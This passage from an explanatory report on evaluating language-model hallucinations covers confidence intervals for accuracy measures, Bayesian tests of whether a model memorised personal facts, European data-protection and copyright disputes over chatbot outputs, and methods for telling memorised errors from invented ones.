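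Evaluators can't know which of these readers they have, so they should publish all three counts. Readers can then work out any of the measures. They can sometimes recover the counts from two of the measures, as with Fable 5.2's wrong answers, but rounding makes the result less exact. Evaluators who also grade some answers as partly correct need to publish four counts, because readers can't otherwise tell those answers from non-answers.

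### Adding confidence intervals

The counts also depend on which questions happened to be in the test. For any measure that is a simple share s of n replies, a rough 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

Here n is the measure's denominator, which is not always the number of questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted only about 2,080 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so its selective risk has a wider margin of error than its accuracy.

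| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% ± 1.2 | 24% ± 1.3 |
| Wrong | 26% ± 1.3 | 75% ± 1.3 |
| Non-answer | 52% ± 1.5 | 1% ± 0.3 |
| Selective risk | 54% ± 2.1 | 76% ± 1.3 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 33% ± 1.6 | 99% ± 0.4 |

The 2-point difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, before allowing for rounding in the published figures, so o4-mini's one advantage could be close to zero. The 49-point difference in wrong answers has nearly the same margin of error, so it is not in doubt.

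Both models answered the same questions, so an evaluator with the individual grades can usually compare them more precisely question by question. The easiest way to get an interval for the F-score and penalised scores is to resample. A program draws 4,326 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If many questions are closely related, the program should draw them in whole groups. None of these intervals account for the grader's mistakes, which need a separate correction.

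The margin of error on the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate tends to widen as models improve, because the rate depends only on the questions they fail to answer correctly. Fable 5.2 failed to answer about 630 of the 3,000 questions correctly, so its rate of 57% has a margin of about 4 points, on top of the uncertainty from rounding. A model with 95% accuracy would have only 150 such questions, so a rate near 50% would have a margin of 8 points. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol each got 70% of the questions right, the 4-point gap between their rates would have a margin of about 4.6 points and could be due to chance.

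## What each grade shows about memorised data

People worried about personal or copyrighted data want to know whether a model has memorised a particular fact, meaning that it stored the fact during training and can reproduce it. The three grades describe what the model wrote, so they don't always show whether it memorised the fact. A model may answer correctly without having memorised the fact, answer wrongly without having made something up, or refuse even though it knows the answer.

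A correct answer can be a lucky guess or a good inference. A model can infer from a Norwegian name that someone is a Norwegian citizen without having read anything about that person. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, cites research in which large models worked out traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

A wrong answer can be memorised too. If a web page in the training data gives a false birthday, the model may repeat it. Or the model may have stored the right birthday but failed to produce it for this prompt. According to Staufer, small changes of style or translation into another language can affect what a model outputs, and mentioning other true facts about the person can help. One of Staufer's prompts therefore gives the citizenship, birthplace and occupation of the rapper 50 Cent before it gets to his number of children.

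A model may refuse a question even if it has memorised the answer, for example because it follows a privacy rule. On ordinary trivia, missing knowledge seems to be the more common reason for refusals, though GPT-5-mini answered some additional SimpleQA questions correctly when told never to abstain.

### Weighing a reply as evidence

A reply is evidence of memorisation if it is more probable from a model that has memorised the fact than from one that hasn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds before the reply by this ratio gives the odds after it:

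odds after = odds before × P(reply if memorised) / P(reply if not memorised).

Let r be the chance that the model recalls a memorised fact when asked, and g the chance that a guess is right. Assume for now that the model always answers, and guesses whenever it recalls nothing. A model that has memorised the fact is then right with probability r + (1 − r)g, and one that hasn't is right with probability g. The likelihood ratios are

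- for a correct answer, (r + (1 − r)g) / g, which equals 1 − r + r/g;
- for a wrong answer, (1 − r)(1 − g) / (1 − g), which equals 1 − r.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has memorised a given person's birthday, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model recalls memorised birthdays 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 + 0.6 × 365, or about 219. That raises the odds to about 55 to 1, a probability of 98%. A wrong answer has a ratio of 0.4 and lowers the probability to 9%.

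The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 people, where the model has memorised the relevant fact for 200 of them. The last two rows replace the birthday with a yes-or-no attribute, so a guess is right half the time.

| Reply | From the 200 memorised facts | From the other 800 | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct birthday | 120.2 | 2.2 | 98% |
| Wrong birthday | 79.8 | 797.8 | 9% |
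| Correct yes-or-no attribute | 160 | 400 | 29% |
| Wrong yes-or-no attribute | 40 | 400 | 9% |

A correct yes-or-no answer is weak evidence of memorisation because most correct answers are lucky guesses. Counting all 560 correct answers as memorised would misclassify 400 of them.

Wrong answers have the same weight in both cases, since their likelihood ratio depends only on recall. If a prompt retrieves memorised facts just 10% of the time, a wrong answer lowers the probability that the model has memorised the fact from 20% to only 18%. An evaluator who tries one prompt, gets a wrong date and concludes that the model hasn't memorised the right one is assuming that the prompt works well.

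A refusal doesn't change the probability that a birthday was memorised if the model is equally likely to refuse whether or not it was. For example, if a model declines every question about private people's birthdays, the probability stays at 20%. But some models try to recall the date and say "I don't know" only when they fail. Such a model would decline on 80 of the 200 memorised birthdays and on all 800 of the others, so its refusal would lower the probability to 9%, the same as a wrong answer did. How much a refusal changes the probability therefore depends on why the model refuses, which may not be clear from its wording.

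The starting probability is often the hardest number to justify. It should be higher for celebrities than for private people, since Staufer found that memorisation rises with a person's web presence and with model size. For someone hardly mentioned online, it might be one in 1,000. A correct birthday would then raise it only to about 18%, so a lucky guess would still be the more likely explanation.

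Kalai and colleagues offer a rough guide to how many birthdays a model can know. Statisticians can estimate how many items a sample has missed by counting those that appear in it exactly once. Kalai and colleagues use this method to argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That would cap the average starting probability at around 80%. However, few outsiders can count the birthdays in a company's training data, and the average is weak evidence about whether a model knows a particular person's birthday.

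### How easy the answer is to guess

A model can guess right more often than if it chose evenly among all the possible answers, because it can favour common values or take hints from a name. The next table keeps the 20% starting probability and 60% recall, and changes only how often a guess would be right.

| What the model gets right | Chance of a correct guess | Probability that it memorised the fact |
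|---|---|---|
| Several lines of a text, word for word | practically 0 | nearly 100% |
| A home town that fits the name | 4% | 79% |
| A trait it can usually infer | 85% | 22% |
| A fact it can look up with web search | 99% | 20% |

The chances of a correct guess are only illustrative, but they show why a single accuracy figure for "personal data" is hard to interpret. A model could get 85% of people's citizenships right by guessing from their names. Getting 5% of their birthdays right would be much better evidence of memorisation, because guessing would get only about 0.3% right.

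Staufer tries to remove the guessable part. The method turns a fact into a sentence, such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris", and measures the probability the model assigns to it. It then subtracts the probability of the same statement about an unnamed person, and adjusts for people with similar names. If Paris is just a popular birthplace, or the name just sounds French, most of Paris's advantage over other cities should disappear. The fact counts as learned if the true value still ranks above the false ones tested.

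Staufer applied this method to 200 people and 15 openly available models. The method uses the model's probabilities instead of its replies, so it can detect a fact that the model would have failed or declined to give in a conversation. The result still depends on the wording of the sentence, so Staufer scores several paraphrases.

### Kalai's birthday, asked three times

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the birthday of its lead researcher, Adam Kalai, as an example. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

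If the three attempts were independent and recall were 60%, a model that had memorised the right date would miss it all three times with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. Three wrong answers would then reduce the probability that the model had memorised the date from 20% to 1.6%. But the attempts may not be independent. If the prompt failed to retrieve the date once, it might fail every time, in which case three wrong answers are hardly better evidence than one and the probability stays near 9%. Rewording the question would help more than repeating it.

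The differing dates also count against a memorised false date, though less strongly, because the model could have memorised one of the three and guessed the other two. A model that recalls a memorised false date 60% of the time would give three different wrong dates about 35% of the time, compared with about 98% for a model guessing at random. Guessing is the best explanation of the three replies. Kalai and colleagues point to several methods that use inconsistent answers to detect hallucinations.

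Disagreement between models doesn't by itself show that any of them was guessing. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title, year and university. At most one of the titles could have been right, and in fact all three were wrong. But each model might have given the same title every time it was asked.

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had answered 15 June three times. If it were guessing, with every date equally likely, its second and third answers would both match the first only about once in 133,000 tries. A model that had memorised that date would give it all three times in about one case in five. The repetition looks like overwhelming evidence that the model had memorised a false date.

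Repeating the same date doesn't prove that a model memorised it, because a model can also guess consistently. At temperature 0, it will usually repeat its answer either way. Even at higher temperatures, a model that has never seen Kalai's birthday might give one date a 60% probability, perhaps because that date is common in the training data or belongs to someone with a similar name. It would then repeat the date as often as if it had memorised it. The reference answer could also be wrong.

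Pesch, a legal scholar, similarly argues that it is difficult to tell hallucinated data from memorised data without either the training data, which themselves contain mistakes, or an experiment with suitable controls. The argument appears in *AI hot mess*, an analysis of German court cases about Meta's AI training.

### Replies that are partly true

Many false statements about people are not invented from nothing. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, describe several that seem to combine real facts wrongly:

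- ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower.
- A chatbot gave an aerospace expert called Jeffrey Battle the crimes of a convicted terrorist with the same name.
- A website attributed a quotation to Reuben Binns himself, apparently written by a language model, and called him a professor at Cambridge. He works at Oxford.

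All of these answers would be graded wrong, but they are not entirely invented. A model that links Hood to the right scandal but gets his role wrong has probably learned something about him, unless the question supplied the link. In Battle's case, the model attributed another man's real crimes to a real expert.

The best-known case is more extreme. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the digital rights group sent to Norway's data protection authority, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who isn't a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this happened, but Holmen does have three sons, his home town is Trondheim, as the reply implied, and noyb calls the age gap between the boys in the reply "eerily similar" to the real one.

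The true details in the reply, Trondheim and three sons, are evidence that ChatGPT had memorised something about Holmen. A single grade for the whole reply would hide this, because the grade would be "wrong" and the usual inference would be that it had memorised nothing about him. Suppose a guess would name Trondheim one time in 25 and three sons one time in 50. A model with no information would then get both right about once in 1,250 attempts. If the chance that ChatGPT had memorised these details about an ordinary Norwegian was one in 1,000 beforehand, and it would recall them together 60% of the time if it had, the match would raise that chance to about 43%.

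These numbers are invented, and the real probability is probably lower because of how the case came to light. Many people ask chatbots about themselves, and some will see true details by coincidence. Those people have more reason to complain than people whose replies were obviously about nobody in particular. Still, the calculation shows that the true details should be considered separately from the murders. The model could have memorised the details but not the murders, or the murders could come from another family's case.

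A better method is to divide the reply into claims, each with a person, a property and a value, as Staufer does when testing for individual facts. "Holmen, home town, Trondheim" then has its own grade and its own probability of being guessed correctly. The grade for the whole reply is still useful for judging whether it misleads readers. Someone who reads that Holmen is a murderer has been badly misled, and two correct details make the story more believable.

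### The dispute over data protection

The difference between a false reply and a memorised fact matters in practice under European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people request a copy, correction or deletion of their data. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether these rights apply only to what a chatbot writes or also to the model behind it.

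noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) announced an earlier complaint, to the Austrian authority, from a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identifies the complainant as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block it only by blocking all information about him. noyb also objects that OpenAI didn't disclose what data it processed about Schrems or where they came from.

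The complaint about Holmen is narrower. It is based on the GDPR's accuracy principle, and the requested remedy is an order from the regulator for OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model to produce accurate results about him.

Neither accuracy claim requires proof that the model had memorised the false information. A guessed birthday is as inaccurate as a memorised one. The three grades bear on the two possible claims in different ways:

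| Grade | Is the output inaccurate? | Does the model contain the true fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Probably, if the fact is hard to guess |
| Wrong | Yes, if the reference answer is right | Less likely than before, but possible |
| Non-answer | No, because it states nothing | Depends on why the model declined |

If a chatbot gave everyone's birthday correctly, its answers would be perfectly accurate, and they would be very strong evidence that its model contained personal data. Blocking a name turns a wrong answer into a non-answer, which stops the inaccurate output but leaves any data the model has stored in place.

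Even the claim about output depends on a disputed point, which is whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen answered that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual, and reported that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was now handling the Holmen complaint. Holmen's case seems strong on that test, since ChatGPT presented the murders as news and included his full name.

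*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, makes the best-known argument that models contain no personal data. The commissioner, who enforces the GDPR in that German state, pointed out that a model breaks a name such as Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts how strongly such fragments are related. On this view, if "ller" often follows "Mü", that is a pattern of the German language, not information about a particular woman.

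The paper also argued that output can match the training data by coincidence, that extracting personal data usually takes a deliberate attack, and that checking the result requires the training data. This effort matters because the EU's highest court counts information as personal data only if someone can identify the person lawfully and without disproportionate effort. In the commissioner's view, people like Holmen could still demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's input and output, but not for the model itself.

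The argument from fragments seems weak, because any stored text consists of small pieces that mean nothing alone. The test should be whether the right question brings the information back. PPC Land's *Study large language models qualify as personal data* quotes researchers who reply that "the format in which information is encoded is irrelevant". The point about coincidence is sound for facts that are easy to guess. But when a model answers a plain question with a fact that is very hard to guess, the answer is strong evidence of memorisation, even if nobody can inspect the training data. It is less clear whether plain questions about private people often produce such answers, and the argument about effort is stronger there.

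The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in December 2024. In Staufer's summary, the Board holds that a model trained on personal data can't be assumed to be anonymous, and that those responsible for it have to assess whether someone could extract personal data by means reasonably likely to be used. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, concludes that a company would have to make this check before using a model, and that it would take considerable effort.

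The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection no longer relies on its 2024 position. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, describes the Board's opinion as replacing that position. The commissioner now concentrates on whether chatbots have safeguards against extracting personal data. Pesch reports, citing two people who attended, that the commissioner had already dropped the old view in May 2025, at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's plan to train on users' posts. The court allowed the training.

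*Language models with and without personal data*, by VISCHER, another law firm, takes a middle position. It holds that the same model can contain personal data in one application and not in another, depending on whether anyone there is reasonably likely to use a prompt that brings the data out. Recall plays a similar role in the calculation above, where a test result depends on both the prompt and what the model has stored.

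In November 2025, a Munich court went further in a copyright case, ruling for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI over song lyrics that included Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the court compared the original lyrics with the output and held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the models because the models could reproduce them. This was much stronger evidence than a matching birthday, since a model is very unlikely to produce long passages of a song word for word by luck.

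The Munich court reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 about Suno, a company whose AI generates music. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports the court's finding that memorising the works in a model hosted on German servers was itself infringing copying. The Suno judgment isn't final, and the OpenAI one is under appeal. Both concern copyright, so neither decides whether a model that can state someone's birthday contains personal data. But they make it harder to argue that, because a work is spread over billions of numbers, a model can't contain it.

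A chatbot's correct answer can come from text it looked up rather than from memory or luck. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over replies from its Gemini chatbot, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) wrote that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles, but that the chatbot had presumably used them to answer questions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), explains that Gemini can retrieve articles from the web in real time. Szpunar therefore advised the Court to reject the questions about training as inadmissible, and that live use of articles can infringe publishers' rights.

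The same problem now affects any new test of Holmen's question. noyb notes that OpenAI has since released a model that searches the web, which may make the murder story less likely to recur. A correct reply from that model could come from a page it had just read.

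## Tests that separate a memorised error from an invented one

A wrong answer gets the same grade whether the model memorised a falsehood during training or made one up when answering. Telling the two apart takes further tests, with web search turned off so that the model can't take the answer from a web page. Researchers built most of these tests to detect memorised facts, labels or passages, so evaluators have to adapt some of them to wrong answers.

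### Matching a known error

Suppose an encyclopedia misprints a minor composer's birthday as 17 March, and a model gives the same wrong date. A random guess would give that date about once in 365 tries, so the match is strong evidence that the model memorised the misprint, though perhaps from another page that copied it. A match is much weaker evidence when the mistake is a natural one. Many people confuse a particle's half-life with its average lifetime, and a model could make the same mistake without having read it anywhere.

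Conversely, if a model repeats hardly any of the many known errors in a source, it probably isn't reciting that source. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, applied this reasoning to a public benchmark of word meanings. Each item is a word in a sentence, and the system has to choose among the senses listed in WordNet, an electronic dictionary.

Three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 doubtful items without knowing which sense was the published label. Their verdicts changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. For example, one sentence described American companies winning stakes in two of ten auctioned "fields". The published label was the sense meaning land cleared of trees, but the lexicographers chose the sense that covers oil fields.

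After the lexicographers corrected the published labels, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 95.6%, and Claude Fable 5's from 91.9% to 95.2%. A model that had memorised the old labels would have kept giving them and lost points. The new labels didn't exist when the models were trained, so the models can't have copied them. The table shows results on the 211 corrected items, including those for two older systems, ConSeC and BEM.

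| System | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Same grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 17 | 17 |
| ConSeC | 113 | 79 | 19 |
| BEM | 95 | 79 | 37 |

Philippov and colleagues conclude that the language models reached the same judgments as the lexicographers instead of repeating the published labels. They call this "evidence, not proof", and add that the evidence limits only how much the models could have memorised these labels. The models could still have memorised examples of the correct usage.

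The

 way items were selected weakens the GPT-5.5 result. Lexicographers reviewed an item only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disputed its label, so GPT-5.5 was unlikely to repeat the old label on the items they reviewed. Claude Fable 5 is a fairer case because Anthropic released it after the selection. But leading models tend to agree with one another, so the selection probably also excluded items on which Claude would have repeated the old label. A random sample of items would be a better test.

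The older systems repeated the published label on 79 of the 211 items, or 37%. They probably had not memorised those labels, because both systems learned from a different collection of labelled text. More likely, the people who labelled the two collections had similar habits. The reviewed items also offered fewer than eight senses on average, and the published label was often plausible. A match with a known error is strong evidence of memory only when the model was unlikely to make the same error some other way.

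### Asking about invented names

Some wrong answers are defaults that a model gives when it doesn't know the answer. If a model gives 1 January as the birthday of many people who don't exist, it is probably guessing when it gives that date for a real person. Questions about invented people therefore show how often guessing produces a particular answer.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) paired each of 995 public figures with up to four other names as controls: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and an unrelated invented name matched for region and gender. They excluded names that belonged to other notable people.

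Three models were first shown each name alone and asked whether they recognised a specific person. They answered yes for 93% to 99% of the public figures, but Gemini 3.8 Flash also answered yes for 19.9% of the invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna for 14.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 5.1%. A yes is therefore poor evidence that a model knows of someone unless invented names are tested as a control.

In the main experiment, the models were instructed to label short texts using only what each text supported. The texts gave no occupation, age or country. One mentioned only that Sheryl Crow enjoyed walking and grew vegetables, yet GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment. It supplied the remembered occupation for 17.0% of the public figures and for none of the invented names. Sharing a first name or surname with a famous person had no effect, and near misses produced such labels about 1% of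 the time. Of the 359 unsupported labels it gave to public figures, 354 were true of the person named, which guessing could hardly explain.

Wang and Song were looking for true facts in places where they didn't belong, but the same controls can help explain wrong answers. Let a be the share of replies about real people that repeat a known published error, and g the share that would do so by guessing, estimated from the controls. If x is the share that comes from memory, then

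a = x + (1 − x)g, so x = (a − g)/(1 − g).

Suppose a database has the wrong birthday for 200 people, and a model repeats the database's date for 24 of them, or 12%. If it gives the same dates to 1% of the matched invented names, x is (0.12 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 11%, so about 22 of the 24 matches would come from memory. Subtracting g from a gives almost the same result when guesses rarely match, but gives too low a figure for yes-or-no questions. If a model repeats 56% of the errors and guessing would produce 50%, subtraction gives 6%, while the formula gives 12%.

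Questions about invented people can mislead as controls because a model may decline them more often than questions about real people, which would make guessing look rarer than it is. Near-miss names are also risky, because an answer about "Sheryl Craw" might still come from what the model memorised about Sheryl Crow. The three models linked between 66% and 95% of near-miss names to the famous person.

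A model may have memorised facts about real people even if its results for real and invented names don't differ. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could identify nearly all of the public figures, but they never filled in a missing occupation, age or country because they were following the instructions. The prompt also affected GPT-5.6 Luna, whose rate of filling in missing occupations rose from 17.0% to 29.3% when a sentence promised a bonus for every specific label.

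An earlier test, the name cloze, made guessing hard in a different way. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Kent Chang and colleagues took short passages from novels that each contained only one name, a character's. They removed the name and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to supply it. The rest of the passage rarely revealed the name, so a correct answer was good evidence that the model had memorised the text. The models did better on books whose passages appear often on the web. A wrong name is harder to interpret. A common first name is probably a guess, whereas the name of another character in the same novel suggests that the model at least recognised the book.

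### Ranking the answer against alternatives

Staufer's ranking test can find a memorised fact about a person that the model's reply left out or got wrong. It ranks the true value among 100 alternatives by how strongly the model links each one to that person.

An evaluator could also add the model's wrong answer to the list. Suppose a model said that Simone de Beauvoir was born in Rouen, where she once taught, and the test gave these hypothetical results.

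| City | Times likelier with her name than with "this person" | Same ratio for similar names | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouen | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris (true) | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Lyon | 3 | 3 | 1 |

De Beauvoir's name makes Paris 12 times more likely, but similar names make it three times more likely, so dividing leaves a factor of four. (Staufer subtracts logarithms instead.) Rouen ranks first, and both cities are far ahead of Lyon. This pattern would suggest that the model had linked de Beauvoir to both cities and confused the place where she taught with her birthplace. If Rouen had scored no higher than Lyon, invention would be a better explanation, but the answer would be graded "wrong" in either case.

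Staufer's results show that testing a fact with a single wording can miss much of what a model has memorised. Under the strict rule, a fact counts as memorised only if the true value ranks first among 101 candidates in all 11 wordings of the sentence. Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B met that standard for 38.8% of the tested facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known ones. When ranking first in just one of the 11 wordings was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. Luck explains little of that increase, since the true value would rank first by chance about 1% of the time in one try, and at least once in 11 independent tries about 10% of the time.

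The test needs the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't show. Its result also depends on the choice of alternatives, since a true value may rank first only because the others are implausible or ungrammatical in the sentence. The test can miss a memorised fact, for example if the model ranks "mathematician" above the reference answer, "logician". A high rank also doesn't show where the model picked up the association.

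### Planting facts in the training data

Outsiders usually don't know what text a model was trained on. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), a different team from SimpleQA's, solved this problem by training their own models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on a large collection of web text. They used only that text for half of the main models and added planted material for the other half, including biographies of invented people. One of these people was Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, on 15 May 1968.

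The researchers planted different biographies 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and left others out as controls. They asked the models for missing details in several ways. One of the 8-billion-parameter models got close to 100% of the details right after only 16 copies when the prompt repeated much of the biography. Accuracy fell significantly when the prompt gave only the name.

An ordinary question is like the name-only prompt. A model asked where Dora Sloan went to college might name the wrong college, even though it would have named the right one if the prompt had included the earlier lines of her biography.

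For this reason, question answering gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. Suppose that name-only questions recover 30 of 100 planted facts, and fuller prompts recover another 50. The model has memorised at least 80, and a better prompt might recover some of the remaining 20.

Even reversing a question can change the result. Wei and colleagues also planted chats under made-up usernames. The models did little better than chance when given a username and asked to pick the matching personal description from ten. When given the description and asked to pick the username, they were right at most 34% of the time, for chats planted 64 times; chance was 10%.

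A model may also fail to reproduce what it has memorised when the test format changes. The Hubble researchers planted questions from WinoGrande, a test of reading and common sense, as multiple-choice items. When they tested the same items as sentences to complete, the models did worse than on items they had never seen, and accuracy fell further as the number of planted copies rose. This is another reason to be cautious about the corrected labels in the word-meaning study, because a model could have memorised a published label in one format and not reproduced it in that study's multiple-choice prompt.

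It isn't clear when extra context helps. Staufer found that putting other true facts about a person before the sentence lowered memorisation rates in every model tested, but extra details helped in Hubble. One likely reason is that Hubble's longer prompts reproduced the planted text, which may have cued the next line. An evaluator who suspects that an answer came from a particular document should therefore try a prompt that copies the document's wording.

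Hubble also shows that finding a falsehood in the training data doesn't prove that the model memorised it. When the researchers planted material only in the first quarter of training, the final model hadn't retained it. Models also remembered material less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger training set. Commercial models have far more parameters, which strengthens memorisation, and far more training text, which weakens it, so Hubble's figures can't be used to estimate how many copies such a model would need.

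### How often the fact appears

When evaluators can't search the training data, they can estimate how often a fact appears there. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) uses citation counts as a rough measure for academic papers. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 didn't exist.

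Among the papers that existed, GPT-4.1 more closely reproduced the details of those with more citations (the correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75). Niimi estimates that the model starts to shift from making up details to recalling them at around 90 citations and reproduces references almost word for word above about 1,200.

The upper threshold seems too neat because it is the citation count of a single paper, the least cited of those that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. Niimi also lists errors for papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The counts date from October 2025, more than a year after the model's knowledge cutoff, so they overstate how often each reference could have appeared in its training data. Citation counts can still help judge whether a wrong detail is more likely to be a guess, but they can't settle a particular case.

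Different parts of one reference can have different origins. GPT-4.1 was more likely to get the title and first author right as a paper's citations increased, even among less-cited papers. Co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong for less-cited papers and began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year didn't depend on citations, and Niimi suggests that the model was estimating when the topic had been popular. The prompt may also be responsible, because it asked for recent papers and used 2023 in its example. All four of the incorrect references that Niimi compares with the real ones are dated 2023.

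A model can also blend frequently repeated facts. "Generative adversarial networks", which has 19,612 citations, shares its lead author with a famous earlier paper, "Generative adversarial nets". GPT-4.1 gave the right authors but the wrong title, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi thinks the model merged similar papers. If so, it invented the title mostly from memorised parts, and calling the whole reference either memorised or invented would be misleading.

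### Falsehoods from the model's own reasoning

A model can also memorise a falsehood that it produced itself. After learning from text, many models go through reinforcement learning. They write out their reasoning and an answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so if the reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona, then retracts this and reaches the right answer, the reward reinforces the whole attempt, including the false statement.

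Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models memorise false statements they generate during training. They trained six open models on factual questions and collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers. They then turned each statement into a four-option multiple-choice question that included it as an option, and compared how often the model chose it before and after being rewarded for the attempt that contained it.

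After the reward, the models chose the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often. They chose falsehoods from questions that weren't used in training only 0.17 points more often. Retracting a false statement hardly helped, since the increases for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. When "none of the above" replaced one of the other options, the models chose it 7.23 points less often than before the reward. The falsehoods mostly persisted through a second round of training.

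The average effect is small, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn that choosing a falsehood from a list doesn't mean a model would state it in an ordinary reply. But the models also gave the falsehoods a higher probability when shown only the original question, which is closer to ordinary use.

A wrong answer can be stable and specific to one person without coming from any document. Tests that repeat the question, use invented names or rank alternative answers could all suggest that the model memorised the error, even though a search of the training text would find nothing. This complicates the legal dispute over personal data in models, because a model could contain a false claim about someone that nobody ever published.

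Atmakuru and Goyal could date the change because they saved copies of the model during training. For an open model, an evaluator can often compare the finished version with the one released before reinforcement learning. If only the finished version favours the falsehood, later training is the likely source, although that training can include documents as well as the model's own output.

### Testing a batch of wrong answers

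The cheapest tests should come first, because they leave fewer answers for the slower ones.

1. **Check the reference answers.** Some apparent errors will be right, as in SimpleQA. Divide each remaining reply into separate claims, so that a memorised title doesn't hide a guessed year.
2. **Repeat each question ten times, in fresh conversations and several wordings.** For birthdays, keep any wrong date that appears at least three times. A model that recalls a false date 60% of the time would pass about 99% of the time, while one choosing dates evenly at random would pass about once in 1,100.
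3. **Ask the same question about matched invented names.** If a wrong answer comes up about as often for them, treat it as a default guess.
4. **Search for the remaining falsehoods in likely sources.** Start with widely copied pages, since models memorise repeated text more readily. An arbitrary error that matches a source is the best evidence of a memorised document.
5. **Rank the wrong answer, the true one and plausible alternatives, if the model's probabilities are available.** Try prompts that copy the wording of a suspected source as well. These checks may show that the model has also memorised the true answer.
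6. **Compare earlier versions of the model, if they exist.** This may show whether a falsehood with no known source appeared late in training.

Suppose a model gives 200 wrong birthdays. For 150 of them, the model doesn't repeat any wrong date at least three times in ten answers. Of the other 50, 20 are dates that the model also gives to invented people, and another 12 match an error in a published source. The evaluator can report 170 probable guesses, 12 probable memorised errors and 18 stable errors of unknown origin. Those 18 need their own category because the model may have learned them from a page the search missed, produced them during its own training, or made the same guess each time.
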